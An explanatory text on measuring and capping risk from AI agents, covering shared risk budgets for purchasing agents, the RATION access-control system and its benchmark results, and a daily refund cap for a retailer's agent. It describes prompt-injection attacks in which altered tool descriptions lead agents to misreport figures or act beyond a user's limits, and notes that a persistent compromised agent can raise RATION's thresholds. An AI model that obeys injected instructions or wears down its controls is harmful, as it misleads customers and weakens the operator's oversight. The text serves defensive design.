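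A common unit also helps with choosing between safeguards. Suppose the retailer can afford either a filter that prevents $50,000 a year in wrong refunds or an email restriction that prevents the loss of 400 records a year. The two are worth the same if a record is worth $125, so the retailer can choose by deciding whether a record is worth more or less than that, without setting an exact price. If it refuses to compare them, its choice will still imply a price that nobody has discussed.

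### A risk figure as a spending limit

A company can also use a risk figure to decide when an agent has to stop. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company wanted no more than $250,000 at risk in total. On a normal day, the total stayed within that maximum. When a supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the total at risk averaged 2.4 times the company's maximum with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

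The researchers then gave the agents a shared budget. Each order used up the 95% VaR of its loss after cancellations and resale, which was 52% of the order's value. A $50,000 order therefore took $26,000 from the budget, and the software refused a tenth such order. Total losses stayed within $250,000 in all 300 runs and were usually less than half that, because the average order lost only 25% of its value. However, only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through, and ordinary orders had to wait until the budget renewed.

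The budget is reliable only if the amounts charged to it are accurate. In another test, the alert also made orders harder to cancel, and the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the software's records showed no problem. Charging ES instead of VaR would make the sum safe against correlated losses, but it wouldn't fix this problem, because the charges were estimated when orders were easier to cancel. Where harms have no common unit, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest keeping several budgets.

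### How RATION limits an agent

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, describes a form of risk-based access control that does not estimate losses. Like conventional access control, the system checks whether a program may use a tool. It also tracks what the program has done so far and intervenes when the total gets too high.

Before a task begins, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as "at most three emails" or a particular recipient. It also assigns the task to a category, such as scheduling. The system has already used past runs in that category without attacks to work out which tools such tasks use and the 95th percentile of three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. The calculation is the same as for a 95% VaR, but it uses records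 of normal use, which are plentiful, instead of records of losses.

Ordinary software then checks every tool call. It blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool outside the category's list. If a call would take one of the three quantities over its threshold, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. A compromised agent that persists can therefore get past the thresholds, but not the user's limits, which don't change. Three interventions raise a threshold of 10 calls to almost 34.

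Du and colleagues keep the quantities separate. An earlier design, *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), has a language model combine the risk scores of a task's tools into one number. A single number is easier to compare with a threshold, but an employee who sees a score of 7 can't tell whether the agent has sent too many emails or opened the wrong file.

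They tested RATION on four benchmarks with prompt injections written in advance, counting one attempt per run.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
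| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

These are good results, particularly because the agents still finished their work. Some other defenses stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but agents using them completed far fewer tasks. On the last three benchmarks, though, the researchers used an older model, GPT-4.1, partly so that enough attacks would succeed without a defense.

Most of the protection on AgentDyn came from the simplest rules, the limits taken from the user's request, which cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1% on their own. Adding the list of permitted tools brought it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds brought it to 1.4%.

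The researchers also tried adaptive attackers on DTap's telecom tasks. These attackers knew how RATION worked and could run the agent up to 200 times per task to improve an attack. Their final attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time with one search method and 15.7% with another, compared with 6.4% for the prewritten attacks. Every successful attack altered the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do. The researchers then added a step that restored the original descriptions and ran both search methods again on the improved system, where the attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time.

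RATION assumes that the user is honest, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but not for the retailer. The retailer's user may be a customer who falsely claims a $500 refund, and a limit taken from that customer's request would allow $500, so the retailer has to set its own limits.

### A cap that needs no failure rate

Suppose the retailer's payment system lets the agent pay out no more than $2,000 a day in total. Any further refunds wait for an employee. The most the agent can lose in wrong refunds without an employee's approval is then

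365 × $2,000 = $730,000 a year

Like the limit on lookups in the reverse stress test, this bound doesn't depend on the model. The table shows the average yearly loss if the agent pays a wrong $500 refund in a given share of its 240,000 conversations.

| Share of conversations with a wrong refund | Without a cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $12,000 | at most $12,000 |
| 1% | $1.2 million | at most $730,000 |
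| 100% | $120 million | at most $730,000 |

The cap limits these refunds to $730,000 a year, so neither the VaR nor the ES can exceed that amount at any confidence level. The cap also makes a capital reserve workable again, since $730,000 would cover the refunds in any year. To hold less, the retailer would still have to estimate the failure rate.

The cap works only if it covers every payment method, including gift cards and store credit, and every agent that can pay. The purchasing simulation shows what happens when each agent has its own limit. The agent must also be unable to change the cap.

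The retailer can base the cap on ordinary days. If honest refunds usually come to $1,200 a day, a cap of $2,000 will rarely delay anyone. But if an attacker uses up the $2,000 by nine in the morning, every honest customer who wants a refund must go to the staff for the rest of the day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found a partial remedy for a similar problem, in which one group of agents used up a shared budget and another group could complete only 48% of its work. Giving each group its own part of the budget raised that to 89%. The retailer could likewise reserve part of each day's cap for long-standing customers.

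The bound doesn't cover leaks or refunds that an employee approves by mistake. A cap on record lookups is less useful than a cap on refunds, because it has to leave room for normal work. If most conversations need a lookup, the limit of 100 a day from the reverse stress test would be far too low. The retailer might have to allow 700, and a patient attacker could then copy all 300,000 records in about 14 months. Removing permissions works better against leaks. If the software lets the agent open only the record of the customer who has logged in, and send email only to the address in that record, a hidden instruction can't make it send the database to a stranger.

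Limits on an agent's tools don't cover what it tells people. In one of the attacks on RATION, the agent correctly found that a customer owed $75.89 but reported $80.00 because someone had altered a tool's description. RATION checks the agent's tool calls but not its answers. The retailer's agent could do more damage by assuring a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use. It could do this without spending money or opening a record, and the retailer's liability insurance might not cover any resulting injury.
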